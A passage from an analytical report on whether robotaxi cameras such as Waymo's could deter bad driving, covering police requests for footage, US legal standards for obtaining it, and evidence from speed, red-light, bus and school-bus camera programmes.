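A fatal crash in Tempe, another Phoenix suburb, produced better evidence in September 2025. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), an empty Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off. Waymo said it had given the police that vehicle's number plate, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*. The crash happened at about 1.30 in the morning, so the cameras can evidently capture a readable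 plate at night, at least at close range. It isn't clear whether the police needed a warrant. Waymo had its own reason to help, because the video could show that its car had stopped properly.

Police who wait too long to request footage may find that the company no longer has it. In *Waymo becomes SF burglar's getaway vehicle, and it actually worked*, Alvarez (2026) describes a burglar who took a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco in January 2026, loaded it with stolen clothes and rode away. The police served a warrant on Waymo in April. The account used to book the ride did not help them find the burglar. Waymo no longer had the interior video, and the faces in the exterior video were blurred. By early June the police had made no arrest.

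Waymo blurs faces and number plates in the database it publishes for researchers. If it also blurred them in all its stored street video, nobody could use that video to fine a driver.

Police also collect video from Teslas, and Alvarez notes that they sometimes tow cars to preserve the recordings. These seem to be mostly private cars whose owners hold the video, so they are more like doorbell cameras than a robotaxi fleet. No case is publicly known involving Tesla's own robotaxis, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, or Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go, though there may have been some. The American cases became public through court files and police reports, and requests by Chinese police are less likely to appear in public records.

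### What police have to prove

Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before giving video to the police, and that it will "challenge, limit, or reject" requests that have no valid legal basis or are too broad. Techdirt, in *Waymo Tells Cops*, praised the company for this but pointed out that "court order" is a weaker promise than "warrant", because some orders require much less proof. Techdirt counts subpoenas among them.

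In the United States the main kinds of request differ roughly as follows.

| Request | Who approves it | What police have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Nobody | Nothing, but the company can refuse |
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, grand jury or agency | That the information is relevant to an investigation |
| Court order for records | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
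| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to believe that the place to be searched holds evidence of a crime |
| Emergency request | The company | That someone is in danger of death or serious injury |

Probable cause means a fair probability, which is much less than the proof needed to convict. In Chandler, the judge signed the warrant although the detective could show only that a crime had happened and that a Waymo might have filmed the car.

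Police tend to use a subpoena where one is enough. In the second half of 2012, 68% of the requests Google received from American authorities were subpoenas and 22% were search warrants, according to its *Transparency Report*. Google explained that subpoenas are the easiest to get because they typically don't involve a judge.

With a subpoena, police can get only basic account details from Google, which requires a warrant for the content of emails, documents and photos. A federal law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, protects that content. The Act probably doesn't protect a robotaxi's video of a public street, because the video isn't a customer's message or file. Courts also haven't settled whether the Constitution requires a warrant for such video. Waymo's policy may therefore protect people in the street better than the law does, but Waymo can change it at any time.

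Other operators have had different policies. Cruise said in 2022 that it would hand over video in response to a subpoena as well as a warrant, and that it might volunteer information if public safety was at risk.

A warrant also takes time to get, and the company may delete the video in the meantime. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, an agency can send Google a preservation request, which asks it to set aside a copy while the agency applies for the legal authority to see it. If Waymo accepts similar requests, one sent in January might have saved the video from inside the San Francisco burglar's car.

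### Requests that went unanswered

When Arizona police want video from a shop or a house, they knock on the door and ask for it, according to an interview in ABC15's *Law enforcement using Waymo video footage to solve cases*. The owner can agree to share it. Officers around Phoenix seem to have asked Waymo for video in the same way, even when a Waymo car had been hit, but this often failed.

The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) draws on police records of crashes in which the other driver fled. In Chandler in 2023, a driver hit a Waymo carrying two passengers, one of whom photographed the driver's license plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video but never received it, and they let the case go inactive even though they had the plate. In Tempe that year, an SUV rear-ended a Waymo. Police followed up twice and suspended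 the investigation a month later without the video.

In Mesa in 2024, a Waymo representative cited privacy and would tell the officer only that the suspect was driving a silver Honda SUV. The representative had no authority to decide whether to press charges, and the officer closed the case on the spot. Later that year, a truck hit an empty Waymo in Phoenix. The company's roadside specialist told the officer that the cameras "capture a lot" but that more senior people controlled the footage. In the last entry in the file, the officer wrote that the video would probably reveal more.

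The officers probably asked without a warrant, in which case Waymo was following its policy. Because getting a warrant takes police time, detectives will apply for one when someone may die, but rarely when a robotaxi is dented and nobody is hurt.

Two experts suspected less flattering motives. Josh Kolsrud, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, thought Waymo might be trying to limit its own liability. Missy Cummings, who studies driverless cars at George Mason University, thought companies might not want courts to see phantom braking, when a car brakes suddenly for something that isn't there. Neither produced evidence, but Cummings's point would matter to any reporting scheme, because a video of another driver's offence also shows what the robotaxi was doing, and a defence lawyer would want to see all of it.

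### How many requests there are

Waymo doesn't appear to publish how many requests it receives. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* cites the Guardian's count of at least nine search warrants. The true number is probably higher, because warrants are hard to count from court files and some are sealed, including the Google warrant in the Chandler hit-and-run.

Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information worldwide in the first half of 2025, and disclosed something in more than 80% of cases. A report by the public broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public, describes the total as covering all Google's platforms, including Waymo. There is no separate figure for Waymo, so the total is of little use for judging how often police request robotaxi footage.

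Google's total may also include few, if any, requests for street video. Google defines a request as one for information about someone who uses its services, such as Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger. A warrant for video of a black Jeep concerns a driver who may have no Google account. Waymo also says in its privacy policy that it operates independently from Google, although both belong to Alphabet. Google's total therefore doesn't show that police make thousands of requests for robotaxi video, or that Waymo grants 80% of them.

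### When Waymo calls the police

In the San Mateo case of July 2026, Waymo contacted the police without waiting for a request. The teenagers were firing Orbeez, which are soft, water-filled pellets. Mehta writes in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You* that Waymo's system flagged the behaviour as dangerous, and that an employee watching the live video then reported what looked like a firearm.

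Waymo told the police where the car was and sent the car to a parking lot, according to The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026). A Waymo employee told the two teenagers in the car that it had mechanical trouble, apparently to keep them there, though the doors weren't locked. Several officers arrived with weapons drawn and a police dog, detained the teenagers, and released them to their parents without arresting them. Any charges would depend on the video from inside the car, which the police had not yet seen.

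In Chandler, the police had identified the crime, a judge had approved the search, and Waymo looked only for what the warrant described. In San Mateo, Waymo's staff decided within minutes, with no judge involved, what counted as suspicious. They could do so because constitutional limits on searches generally apply to the government rather than to a company acting on its own. The police then had to rely on what the company told them, and armed officers confronted two children who had a toy.

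There is a good case for letting companies make such calls, because a real gun fired from a moving car could have killed someone before a detective drafted a warrant. Alessandro Acquisti, an MIT professor, told NPR that laws on a duty to report, or even to protect, already exist for carriers like Waymo. He worried that companies might use such duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately.

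Only reports from the company itself could do much about ordinary bad driving, because police can't ask for video of an offence they have never heard of, and nobody calls them about most drivers who run red lights. For robotaxi recordings to raise the chance of a fine, the operator has to look for offences and report them first. The San Mateo case shows that Waymo has staff who can do this in an emergency, but it involved Waymo's own passengers in its own car. Waymo tells riders that it may use cabin cameras to help in an emergency and to check that they are following the rules, but it has no such arrangement with other drivers on the road.

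### What other drivers have to fear

No operator is known to report other drivers' traffic offences routinely, and an operator would have little to gain from doing so. It would have to pay people to review clips and send employees to court, and its own driving would come under scrutiny each time. Reporting drivers might also make its cars a target. When protesters set fire to Waymos in Los Angeles in 2025, the company suspended service in part of the city. Some of the anger apparently came from fear that police would use the cars' video, though NPR found no evidence that they did.

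Drivers who flee a serious crash have more to fear, because police will look for them and will have more than one chance to find them on video. Take the same hypothetical fleet as before, 1,000 robotaxis spread over 3,000 km of street. There is only about a 3% chance that one of them has the scene of a collision in view. But there is on average one robotaxi for every 3 km of street, so a driver who flees for 5 km will pass about 1.7 of them. If the cameras can read the plate 60% of the time, the chance that at least one robotaxi records it is

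$$1 - e^{-0.6 \times 5/3} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. The police still have to know what kind of car to look for, ask before the operator deletes the video, and pick out the right car from others like it. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody gets the benefit of all three obstacles, since no one is looking.

So current practice could deter hit-and-runs if drivers knew about it and thought about it in time. The nearest thing to a test is what drivers do after hitting a Waymo, because its sensors are hard to miss. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026), the other driver fled in 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes that police around Phoenix recorded between September 2020 and December 2024. Per mile driven, Waymos were in 2.4 times as many police-reported hit-and-runs as other drivers in the county.

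This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that cameras alone will make drivers behave, but Waymo says it may just report crashes more consistently than other people do. If it reported every hit-and-run and other drivers reported only 42% of theirs, that would account for the whole difference, and many people don't call the police about a dent. An empty car also has nobody in it to get hurt or shout at the driver, so leaving may feel less serious. Several of these drivers got away because the police never received the video, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what drivers would do if they knew that Waymo always sent the plate to the police.

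## What fixed traffic cameras do to driving

Nobody has tested how people would drive if robotaxis always reported them, but speed cameras are similar. They photograph cars that exceed a set speed, and a public authority fines the owner or driver. Most studies find slower driving and fewer crashes near the cameras, but the effect usually fades within a few hundred metres. Red-light cameras have a weaker safety record.

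### New York's speed cameras

New York City issued its first speed-camera ticket in January 2014 and now has the largest programme in the United States. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) combined data on 2,000 cameras with records of 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets.

Just counting crashes near each camera before and after it arrived would have been misleading. Traffic can change across a whole city, as it did during the pandemic. Cities also tend to put cameras where many crashes have recently happened. Some of those crashes are bad luck, so the number would probably fall the next year even without a camera, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

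The authors used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change near cameras with the change over the same period in places without them. In its simplest form,

$$\text{effect} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

where $C$ is the number of crashes in places that get a camera and $N$ is the number in places that don't. Suppose crashes fall from 100 to 75 near cameras and from 100 to 90 elsewhere. The design treats 10 of the 25 as part of the citywide trend and credits the cameras with the other 15.

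This comparison works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without cameras. New York's slow rollout makes that easier to believe, because streets that have just got a camera can be compared with streets still waiting for one, and the city considered both dangerous enough to need a camera.

Collisions fell by an average of 5% a month after a camera was installed, and injuries by 2.5%. The reported cumulative fall over seven months was 30% for collisions and 16% for injuries. These figures fit a compounding decline, since $0.95^7$ is about 0.70 and $0.975^7$ is about 0.84. If so, collisions were 30% lower by the seventh month, but the average reduction over the seven months was about 18%. Injuries fell about half as much as collisions, which suggests that the crashes the cameras prevented were milder than average.

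Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025) reports these effects within 900 feet (about 275 metres) of intersections. Speeding violations fell sharply from the second month, as would be expected if drivers learned from their first tickets. The study covers only school zones in New York City and omits crashes that were not reported to the police.

Other estimates are lower. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* describes research that followed more than 1,800 of the same cameras from 2019 to 2021. Crashes fell by 14% and speeding violations by 75%, and most cameras took up to six months to have a strong effect. A few had little effect at first, and speeding there rose dramatically during the pandemic. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) estimated that cameras in England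 reduced collisions at their sites by 15%.

New York's Department of Transportation also found 14% fewer injuries and deaths at the locations that got cameras in 2022 than at locations without them. NYC DOT (2025) reports that the average number of tickets per camera per day has fallen 94% since the programme began. This doesn't show that speeding fell as much, because the city may have put its newer cameras on calmer streets, and a speeding car with a hidden plate gets no ticket. Crash counts are better evidence because they don't depend on reading plates.

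A change in the cameras' hours nearly separates the effect of the camera from the effect of the fine. Until the summer of 2022, the cameras operated only on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., so a driver who passed one at midnight could not get a ticket from it. After the city began running them around the clock, overnight and weekend injuries at camera locations fell by nearly 8%. This only compares one year with the next, but it suggests that drivers respond to the penalty as well as to the sight of a camera.

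### Measured speeds in two other cities

San Francisco switched on its speed cameras in March 2025 and began issuing citations that August. After a year, the share of drivers going more than 10 mph over the limit had dropped from 11% to 2% across the 33 camera locations, according to *Mayor Lurie Celebrates 80% Decline In Speeding After One Year* (San Francisco Office of the Mayor). The city calculates that there are now 40,000 fewer cases of dangerous speeding a day.

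The figure compares speeding before and after the cameras, without a control group. But the share of drivers who speed on a street varies much less from year to year than the number who crash, so luck is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. The figure is weak evidence about driving elsewhere in the city.

*Data Enforced* (2021) examined speeds around a camera in Washington, DC, on a road with a 50 mph limit, where drivers get a ticket only above 61 mph. Before the camera, about 5% of vehicles were going fast enough to get a ticket. A year later about 1% were, and the average speed was 50 mph.

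### Cameras that film all the time

Most traffic cameras take a picture only when a sensor detects one type of offence. A robotaxi films continuously and could, with suitable software, look for many offences at once. In *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025) studied fixed cameras that do much the same in a city of about 13 million people in southern China.

Between 2014 and 2016 the city installed two kinds of camera. The older kind used a sensor under the road and detected only cars that ran a red light or went the wrong way. The newer kind recorded video constantly and used machine learning to recognise about 30 offences, including speeding and driving in the wrong lane. Offenders caught by either kind got a text message about the fine.

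The study uses police reports of 51,364 accidents within 100 metres of an intersection. It compares 138 intersections that got only new cameras, and 765 that got only old ones, with 574 that had none during those years but got one by 2021. As in New York, the comparison group consists of places where the city later wanted a camera.

Accidents fell by 8.3% on average at intersections with new cameras, and the reduction grew over the first year. A second statistical method gave a fall of 14.9%. Old cameras made no measurable difference to the total number of accidents. The percentages are approximate because many intersections had no accidents in a given month, so one was added to every count before taking logarithms. The true percentage fall could be larger, and the figures for different kinds of accident don't add up to the total.

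The authors suggest three reasons why the new cameras worked: they detected more offences automatically, their video helped establish who had caused an accident, and drivers learned what the cameras could do. To separate the effects of the first two, the authors sorted accidents by the offence that caused them.

| Offence behind the accident | Change with old cameras | Change with new cameras |
|---|---|---|
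| Running a red light or driving the wrong way, which both kinds detect | −5.0% | −5.7% |
| Texting, not wearing a seat belt and similar offences, which neither kind detects but video may show | No clear change | −4.6% |
| Drunk driving or driving without a licence, which a camera can't establish | No clear change | No clear change |

The first row is good evidence that automatic detection deters people. Each kind of camera reduced accidents from the offences it could detect, and the old cameras seem to have failed overall because they detected so few offences. Across the full range of offences that the new cameras detect, accidents fell by 5.5%.

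The second row is the paper's evidence for an effect of continuous recording, and it is less convincing. A driver who slows down to avoid a speeding fine may also be less likely to crash while texting. Video can also change how the police classify an accident. According to the paper, some reports lacked the information needed to identify a cause, and the cameras could make such reports rarer. Some accidents may therefore have moved to a different category without becoming less common. The city also had no cameras that recorded everything without being used to issue fines, so the study can't show what recording would do on its own.

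A test of whether drivers learned used intersections with an old camera where the city later put a new one 100 to 300 metres away. The new camera couldn't see the first intersection, but accidents there from red-light running, wrong-way driving and offences that only the new cameras and their software could catch still fell by 8.5%. That estimate is only weakly significant; the second method gave a drop of 16.1%. The old and new cameras look alike, so drivers fined by a new one may have assumed that the old one could catch the same offences.

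Cheng and colleagues describe this as deterrence reaching areas without the new cameras, though those intersections did have some kind of camera. Accidents did not change significantly 100 to 300 metres from the newly equipped intersections, so dangerous driving doesn't seem to have shifted to nearby roads or decreased there.

Drivers might make the same mistake about robotaxis. If one operator reported offences and another didn't, few drivers could tell which cars to worry about, so even the cars that didn't report might deter some bad driving.

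### Red-light cameras and rear-end crashes

A driver can avoid a speed-camera fine by easing off the accelerator well in advance. At a red-light camera, the driver has only a second or so after the light turns yellow to decide whether to brake hard or risk a fine. Some drivers who would otherwise have driven through brake instead, and the driver behind may not be ready to stop.

*Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) studies what happened when Houston removed its cameras. The city had put them at 66 intersections and issued about 800,000 tickets of $75 each. In November 2010, residents voted 53% to 47% to ban them, against the wishes of the police and the mayor's office, and the city switched them off.

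Studying the sudden removal of the cameras avoided a problem with earlier research. Houston appears to have chosen its intersections largely because they had a very bad year in 2003, so their accidents were likely to fall anyway. In San Antonio, which had no cameras, accidents at the 66 intersections that were most dangerous in 2003 also fell by about half by 2010. *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, an earlier study by Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein, associated single cameras with almost 30% fewer collisions. Regression to the mean may explain much of the difference between that result and the one from the cameras' removal.

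After Houston turned its cameras off, angle crashes, in which one car typically hits the side of another, rose by 26% compared with similar Houston intersections that had never had a camera. All other crashes fell by 18%. Total crashes fell by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

Before the cameras, about 32% of the crashes at these intersections were angle crashes. At that share, 100 crashes at an intersection with a camera would include 32 angle crashes and 68 others. Removing the camera would increase the angle crashes to about 40 and reduce the others to about 56, for a total of 96. About 13% of angle crashes cause a definite injury, compared with about 7% of the others. At those rates, there would be about nine injury crashes with or without the camera.

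The cameras did deter people from running red lights. Studies that Gallagher and Fisher cite found that red-light running fell by 67% in the eight months after some intersections got cameras, and was back near its old level a year after the cameras were removed. But most people who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic starts moving, so stopping them prevents few collisions. The truck in Phoenix was more dangerous because the Waymo already had a green light.

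Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019, and the governor's office relied heavily on this research. Streetsblog asked the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to review it for *More people will die as a result of Texas red light* (2019). The institute did not object to the study itself but said the authors had "misrepresented the results". Gallagher told Morel (2020), in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, that cameras could still be useful at intersections with many side-on collisions year after year, though redesigning the intersection would be better.

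Reviews of the wider research disagree too. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of such reviews, describes one that found fewer crashes with casualties and another that found about 10% fewer right-angle collisions but 40% more rear-end ones. The overview rated the first review's quality as moderate and the second's as critically low, so the 40% figure deserves some caution. In the Chinese city, Cheng and colleagues looked for an increase in rear-end crashes after new cameras were installed and found none.

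Red-light cameras change how people drive, but it is much less certain that they make an ordinary intersection safer. A robotaxi scheme could have the same problem if drivers braked hard when they noticed a Waymo at the intersection, though many would probably notice it too late to react.

### Braking for the camera

Many drivers slow down for a speed camera and then speed up again, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. *Discovering Speed Changes of Vehicles from Audio Data* describes observations of more than 6,000 drivers at 50 cameras in Poland. A kilometre before the camera, they were driving at 90 to 95 km/h, nearly twice the limit. They braked hard about 450 metres away and drove at a safe speed only within 100 metres of the camera on either side. At one camera on a road with a 70 km/h limit, the average speed was 36 km/h.

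De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues found the same V-shaped pattern on Belgian motorways, where speeds before and beyond the camera were hardly lower than they had been without it. According to *The effectiveness of fixed speed cameras on Iranian taxi drivers*, the pattern is less common where cameras are close together, presumably because drivers gain little by speeding up before the next one.

*Voronoi-Based Heuristic Algorithms for Speed Camera Location Considering Area-Wide Influence* (Fuenzalida de Regil, Yushimito and Moreno, 2026) reviews research on how far a speed camera's effect on driving reaches. Most studies put it at 150 to 300 metres in each direction, and one found slower driving up to 1,000 metres beyond the camera. Some studies also found more crashes nearby when drivers switched to roads without cameras.

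Navigation apps such as Waze tell drivers where the cameras are. That helps them brake before they reach one, but the warnings can also reduce speeding. One study in the review found that Waze's warnings cut the share of drivers who were speeding from 23.4% to 19.8%.

These findings are compatible with the New York results. If drivers slow down within 275 metres of a school, fewer people may get hurt there, even if the same drivers speed up afterwards. A city can put cameras where slow driving matters most, but a robotaxi goes wherever its passengers want, so drivers may slow down in places where slowing does little good.

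### Visible and hidden cameras

Hiding speed cameras should help if drivers brake only for the ones they can see. *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback* (Marciano, Setter and Norman, 2015) tested this with 58 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove the same 24 km road, past ten speed cameras, on three different days. Half could see the cameras, which were yellow boxes on posts. The other half saw only signs at the start warning of cameras somewhere ahead.

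In 50 km/h zones, the median speed was 82.8 km/h with visible cameras and 52.6 km/h with hidden ones. In 90 km/h zones, the medians were 101.3 and 84.6 km/h. The students with visible cameras braked and sped up again throughout the experiment. Those with hidden cameras often drove too fast in the 50 km/h zones on the first day, but mostly kept to the limit after that.

The experiment also varied how soon the students learned of a fine. Some heard a shutter click whenever a camera caught them, and others got an email about two days later. In the 50 km/h zones, the median speed was 64.2 km/h with the click and 71.2 km/h without it. This is some support for the old theory that swift punishment deters people better.

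The gap between 82.8 and 52.6 is almost certainly larger than it would be on a real road. The students lost money for speeding at a camera but earned a small bonus for speeding at ten other points, so those who could see the cameras had a reason to speed between them. They also couldn't hurt anyone. Because every group had cameras, the experiment didn't test whether visible cameras are worse than none. Marciano and colleagues cite two field studies in which hidden enforcement may have reduced speeds and collisions more than visible enforcement did. They also note the opposing view that visible cameras are better for slowing traffic at a particular dangerous spot.

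A hidden camera deters drivers because they can never rule it out. Police can get a similar effect by moving cameras in unmarked vehicles. A robotaxi is just as hard to predict, but it is usually easy to see once it is nearby, especially a Waymo with sensors on its roof. A driver on an empty road can be fairly sure that no robotaxi is close enough to read the plate. So a robotaxi should mostly act like a visible camera, and many drivers would brake when they saw one and speed up when it had gone.

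The exception is a driver who is already speeding when a robotaxi comes round the corner. An app can warn drivers half a kilometre before a fixed camera, but it would have trouble doing that for thousands of moving cars. The only sure way to avoid this is to always keep to the limit. How many drivers would do so depends on how often it happened, and therefore on the size of the fleet. Drivers may also overlook a robotaxi that is three cars behind them in heavy traffic or looks like a private car, which makes it more like a hidden camera.

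### Drivers who keep offending

In New York, 74% of the vehicles that get any camera tickets get no more than one or two a year. But in 2023 more than 12,000 drivers got over 20 each, according to NYC DOT, and such drivers are five times as likely as an ordinary driver to be in a crash that kills or critically injures someone.

Each ticket is $50, so 20 cost at least $1,000. The tickets don't add licence points or raise insurance premiums, so a driver with enough money can treat the fines as a toll.

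Making punishment more certain can't solve this problem, because these drivers already know they will get the ticket. The penalty has to be larger or of a different kind. In *Use speed cameras to change drivers' behavior* (2022), Peter Muennig, a professor of health policy at Columbia University, proposed that cities share information about fines with insurers, so that repeat offenders pay more for insurance. Safety campaigners want the state to require speed-limiting devices in these drivers' cars.

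San Francisco reports that 65% of drivers who received a citation did not receive a second one, and takes this as a sign that they changed their behaviour. Some surely did, but others may rarely drive past a camera, or may have received their first citation only a few weeks before the city counted.

A robotaxi fleet could help find the worst drivers, since it would come across the same cars on many different streets. The operator or the police would have to keep a list of offenders' plates and where each offense happened. The fleet would add little if the only result was another $50 ticket for a driver who already had 20.

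Drivers can also avoid camera fines by covering their plates, bending them, or using fake ones. A police officer can stop a car with a covered plate, but a camera can only photograph it. These tricks also work against a robotaxi, even though its cameras may film the car from several angles. The video could show the car's make, colour and dents, but the police in Chandler had a similar description of the black Jeep and never found the driver. People who hide their plates probably include some of the worst offenders, so camera fines may miss the drivers who most need deterring.

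### Which conditions a robotaxi would share

Drivers learn where a fixed camera is because it stays in one place. In Dallas, intersections with red-light cameras averaged more than 6,000 tickets each in their first year and about 66% fewer in their second. Someone who gets a ticket at one of them knows where to be careful next time. A robotaxi moves around, so a ticket from one wouldn't help a driver predict where the next camera will be. The driver would have to learn to be careful around robotaxis in general. That lesson could apply all over the city, but drivers would take longer to learn it if tickets were rare.

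Penalties from robotaxi cameras would probably be rare. Gallagher and Fisher put the chance of a ticket for running a red light in front of a fixed camera at close to 100%. In their last full year, the cameras at a single Houston intersection produced 17,055 tickets. In the first year without cameras, the police issued 17,282 tickets for red-light running in the whole city. For the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, the chance of a penalty was about 0.8% for a random offence and, on optimistic assumptions, 24% for one in view of a robotaxi. The results from New York and San Francisco are therefore a better guide to how drivers might behave beside a robotaxi that reliably reported them than to how they would behave across a city.

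Another problem is that speed cameras have a better safety record than red-light cameras, but a robotaxi's recordings would be better evidence of red-light running than of speeding.

Fixed cameras also have legal authority from a government. New York's legislature authorised speed cameras in 20 school zones in 2013 and expanded the programme in stages, and California's law limits how many San Francisco may install. Such laws can set the fine and restrict what happens to the pictures. A robotaxi operator has no comparable authority and can only pass on its recordings. Houston voters who disliked the cameras could have them switched off. They could similarly stop a robotaxi company from reporting drivers, but the cars would still need their cameras to drive.

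## Cameras on buses and reports from other road users

About 1,400 New York buses carry cameras that film other vehicles, and the recordings can lead to fines. In Britain, South Korea and Taiwan, members of the public send the police videos of bad driving. These two practices are the closest existing parallels to a robotaxi that reports offences. Both have led to many penalties, but the evidence that they have made people drive better is much weaker.

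### How a bus issues a ticket

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) looks for three main offences: blocking a bus lane, blocking a bus stop, and double-parking along a bus route. According to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement* page, two buses have to record the same vehicle, which must have been double-parked or in the bus stop for more than two and a half minutes, or standing in the bus lane for more than five. The system then sends the video, plate number, place and time to the city's transport department, where an employee checks the case before issuing a fine.

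The first fine is $50, and each later one is $50 more, up to $250. On a new route, drivers get only warnings for the first 60 days, and there are signs about the cameras. As with the city's speed cameras, a ticket doesn't affect the driver's record or insurance.

Requiring a second bus to record the offence is an easy way to avoid mistakes when the offender stays put. If buses come every six minutes, at least two will pass a car that is double-parked for a quarter of an hour. But a truck that runs a red light is gone in two seconds, and a second robotaxi is unlikely to be there to confirm it. New York's programme is therefore a good guide to what robotaxis could do about blocked lanes, but not about dangerous driving.

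### The transit agency's figures

According to the MTA (2025), buses on routes with cameras are 5% faster on average and have 20% fewer collisions, and vehicles block 40% fewer bus stops. Only 12% of drivers commit more than two bus-lane violations after a fine. The MTA gives no control group for any of these figures.

The MTA seems to have broadened its claim of a 20% drop in collisions. When officials presented the figure in March 2025, it covered bus crashes in bus-only lanes and busways, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Freeze Frame* (2025). Only 7% of the streets that buses use had a bus lane. At bus stops, crashes fell by 9%. By December, the MTA was applying the 20% figure to whole routes. Both figures leave out crashes that didn't involve a bus.

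The MTA calculated the 40% figure by comparing the number of tickets when the cameras arrived on each route with the latest number, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Go ACE! Bus Stops Are Clearer Than Ever*. On one Bronx route, the Bx36, tickets for blocking bus stops fell from 4,905 in September 2024 to 754 in November 2025.

Tickets can also fall because drivers hide their plates. Quigley (2026), in *The MTA bus routes that slowed down*, describes dozens of illegally parked cars in the Bronx with towels over their plates or their trunks propped open. The share of vehicle images that the MTA couldn't read rose from about 7% in 2024 to 17% in early 2026, although bad weather and dirty lenses account for some of the unreadable images. If the readable share falls from 93% to 83%, tickets fall by about 11% even if nobody parks differently. So hidden plates could explain part of the 40% drop, but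 probably not most of it.

Buses can also speed up for reasons unrelated to cameras. Students at the City University of New York made a rough comparison, which the agency published in MTA's *Cameras, commutes, and CUNY* (2025). On routes serving the university's campuses, average speeds rose from 7.6 to 8.3 mph where buses had cameras, and from 8.3 to 8.8 mph where they didn't. The difference-in-differences estimate is

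$$(8.3 - 7.6) - (8.8 - 8.3) = 0.2\ \text{mph}$$

or less than a third of the improvement on the camera routes. The comparison is crude, because the camera routes were slower to begin with and may have had more room to improve. But it suggests that a simple before-and-after figure gives the cameras too much credit. NYC DOT's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* makes a similar point about an earlier programme, in which buses sped up by 15% to 31% after the city introduced cameras together with other improvements.

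Quigley found that buses had slowed by 2% or more on at least nine camera routes. The Bx20 slowed the most, from 7.1 to 6.6 mph, and the MTA blamed construction on a bridge.

The cameras have made a ticket more likely. In 2025 they produced about 404,000 double-parking tickets, more than the 387,000 from the city's police and traffic agents. The cameras have probably cleared some bus stops too, since a fall as large as the one on the Bx36 is hard to explain by towels alone.

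### Cameras on school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm, a hinged sign with flashing lights, because children may be crossing. A national survey estimated that drivers illegally passed stopped school buses 39.3 million times in a year, down from 45.2 million the year before, although School Bus Fleet notes that the results are not scientific. Some school districts have put cameras on their buses to catch these drivers. These cameras are a closer parallel to a robotaxi's, because the offence is dangerous and over in seconds, and the proof has to come from a single vehicle.

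In three school districts, camera-equipped buses recorded at least 35 times as many illegal passes as police officers observed, according to a study summarised by Safe Home Alabama.

*Reducing Illegal Passing of Stopped School Buses* (Wright, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), the most careful study of whether drivers then behave better, had a disappointing result. The study, done for the federal road-safety agency, followed a campaign in two neighbouring Pennsylvania cities, Allentown and Bethlehem. Both cities had cameras on their school buses, and the project spent $158,000 between August 2022 and May 2023 on advertising about the cameras and the $300 penalty. Police issued 7,980 citations.

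Illegal passing did not fall during the campaign. In Bethlehem, the cameras recorded 19 to 22 apparent offences per bus per day in the eight weeks before the campaign and 19 to 24 during it. In Allentown, they recorded 11 to 16 before and 11 to 22 during.

Several things may explain this. The share of residents who had recently seen or heard anything about tickets for passing a school bus rose only from 13.7% to 20%, so most drivers may not have noticed the campaign. About 17% of those surveyed didn't know that they had to stop behind a school bus on a two-lane road, so the penalty couldn't deter them. Enforcement also broke down when appeals overwhelmed the local judges, who reportedly dismissed tickets without hearing evidence, and the police became reluctant to certify tickets that would not stand. Allentown's citations stopped in May 2023.

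Wright and colleagues call the results inconclusive. There was no comparison city, and the company that ran the cameras gave them only totals, so they couldn't check whether the recorded offences were real. But the trial is a warning about robotaxis, because good cameras and thousands of tickets were not enough when the courts couldn't keep up with the tickets. School Transportation News reports in *Iowa Study Finds Stop-Arm Cameras Aid Enforcement of Passing Laws* that a study by two Iowa universities also concluded that the cameras can deter drivers if there is a process for turning recordings into violations.

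Camera companies report better results. American Traffic Solutions, which sold the cameras, analysed 290 of them in four states. According to ITS International, it found that violations fell by more than 15% during a school year and that less than 1% of ticketed drivers got a second ticket. In Hillsborough County, Florida, the school district and the company BusPatrol reported 72,000 violations and a repeat rate below 5%. Florida Politics' *‘Delivering real safety results’* presents this as a sign that drivers are learning.

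As with San Francisco's speed cameras, a low repeat rate is weak evidence of learning. Suppose that 72,000 tickets fall at random on a million drivers and that nobody changes their behaviour. The average is then $\lambda = 0.072$ tickets per driver, and the share of ticketed drivers who get at least two is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda} - \lambda e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6%. A repeat rate below 5% is therefore about what one would expect if the tickets had no effect at all. Real offences aren't spread so evenly, so a low rate may still reflect some learning, but it can't show how much. The MTA's 12% figure has the same weakness.

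### Operation Snap

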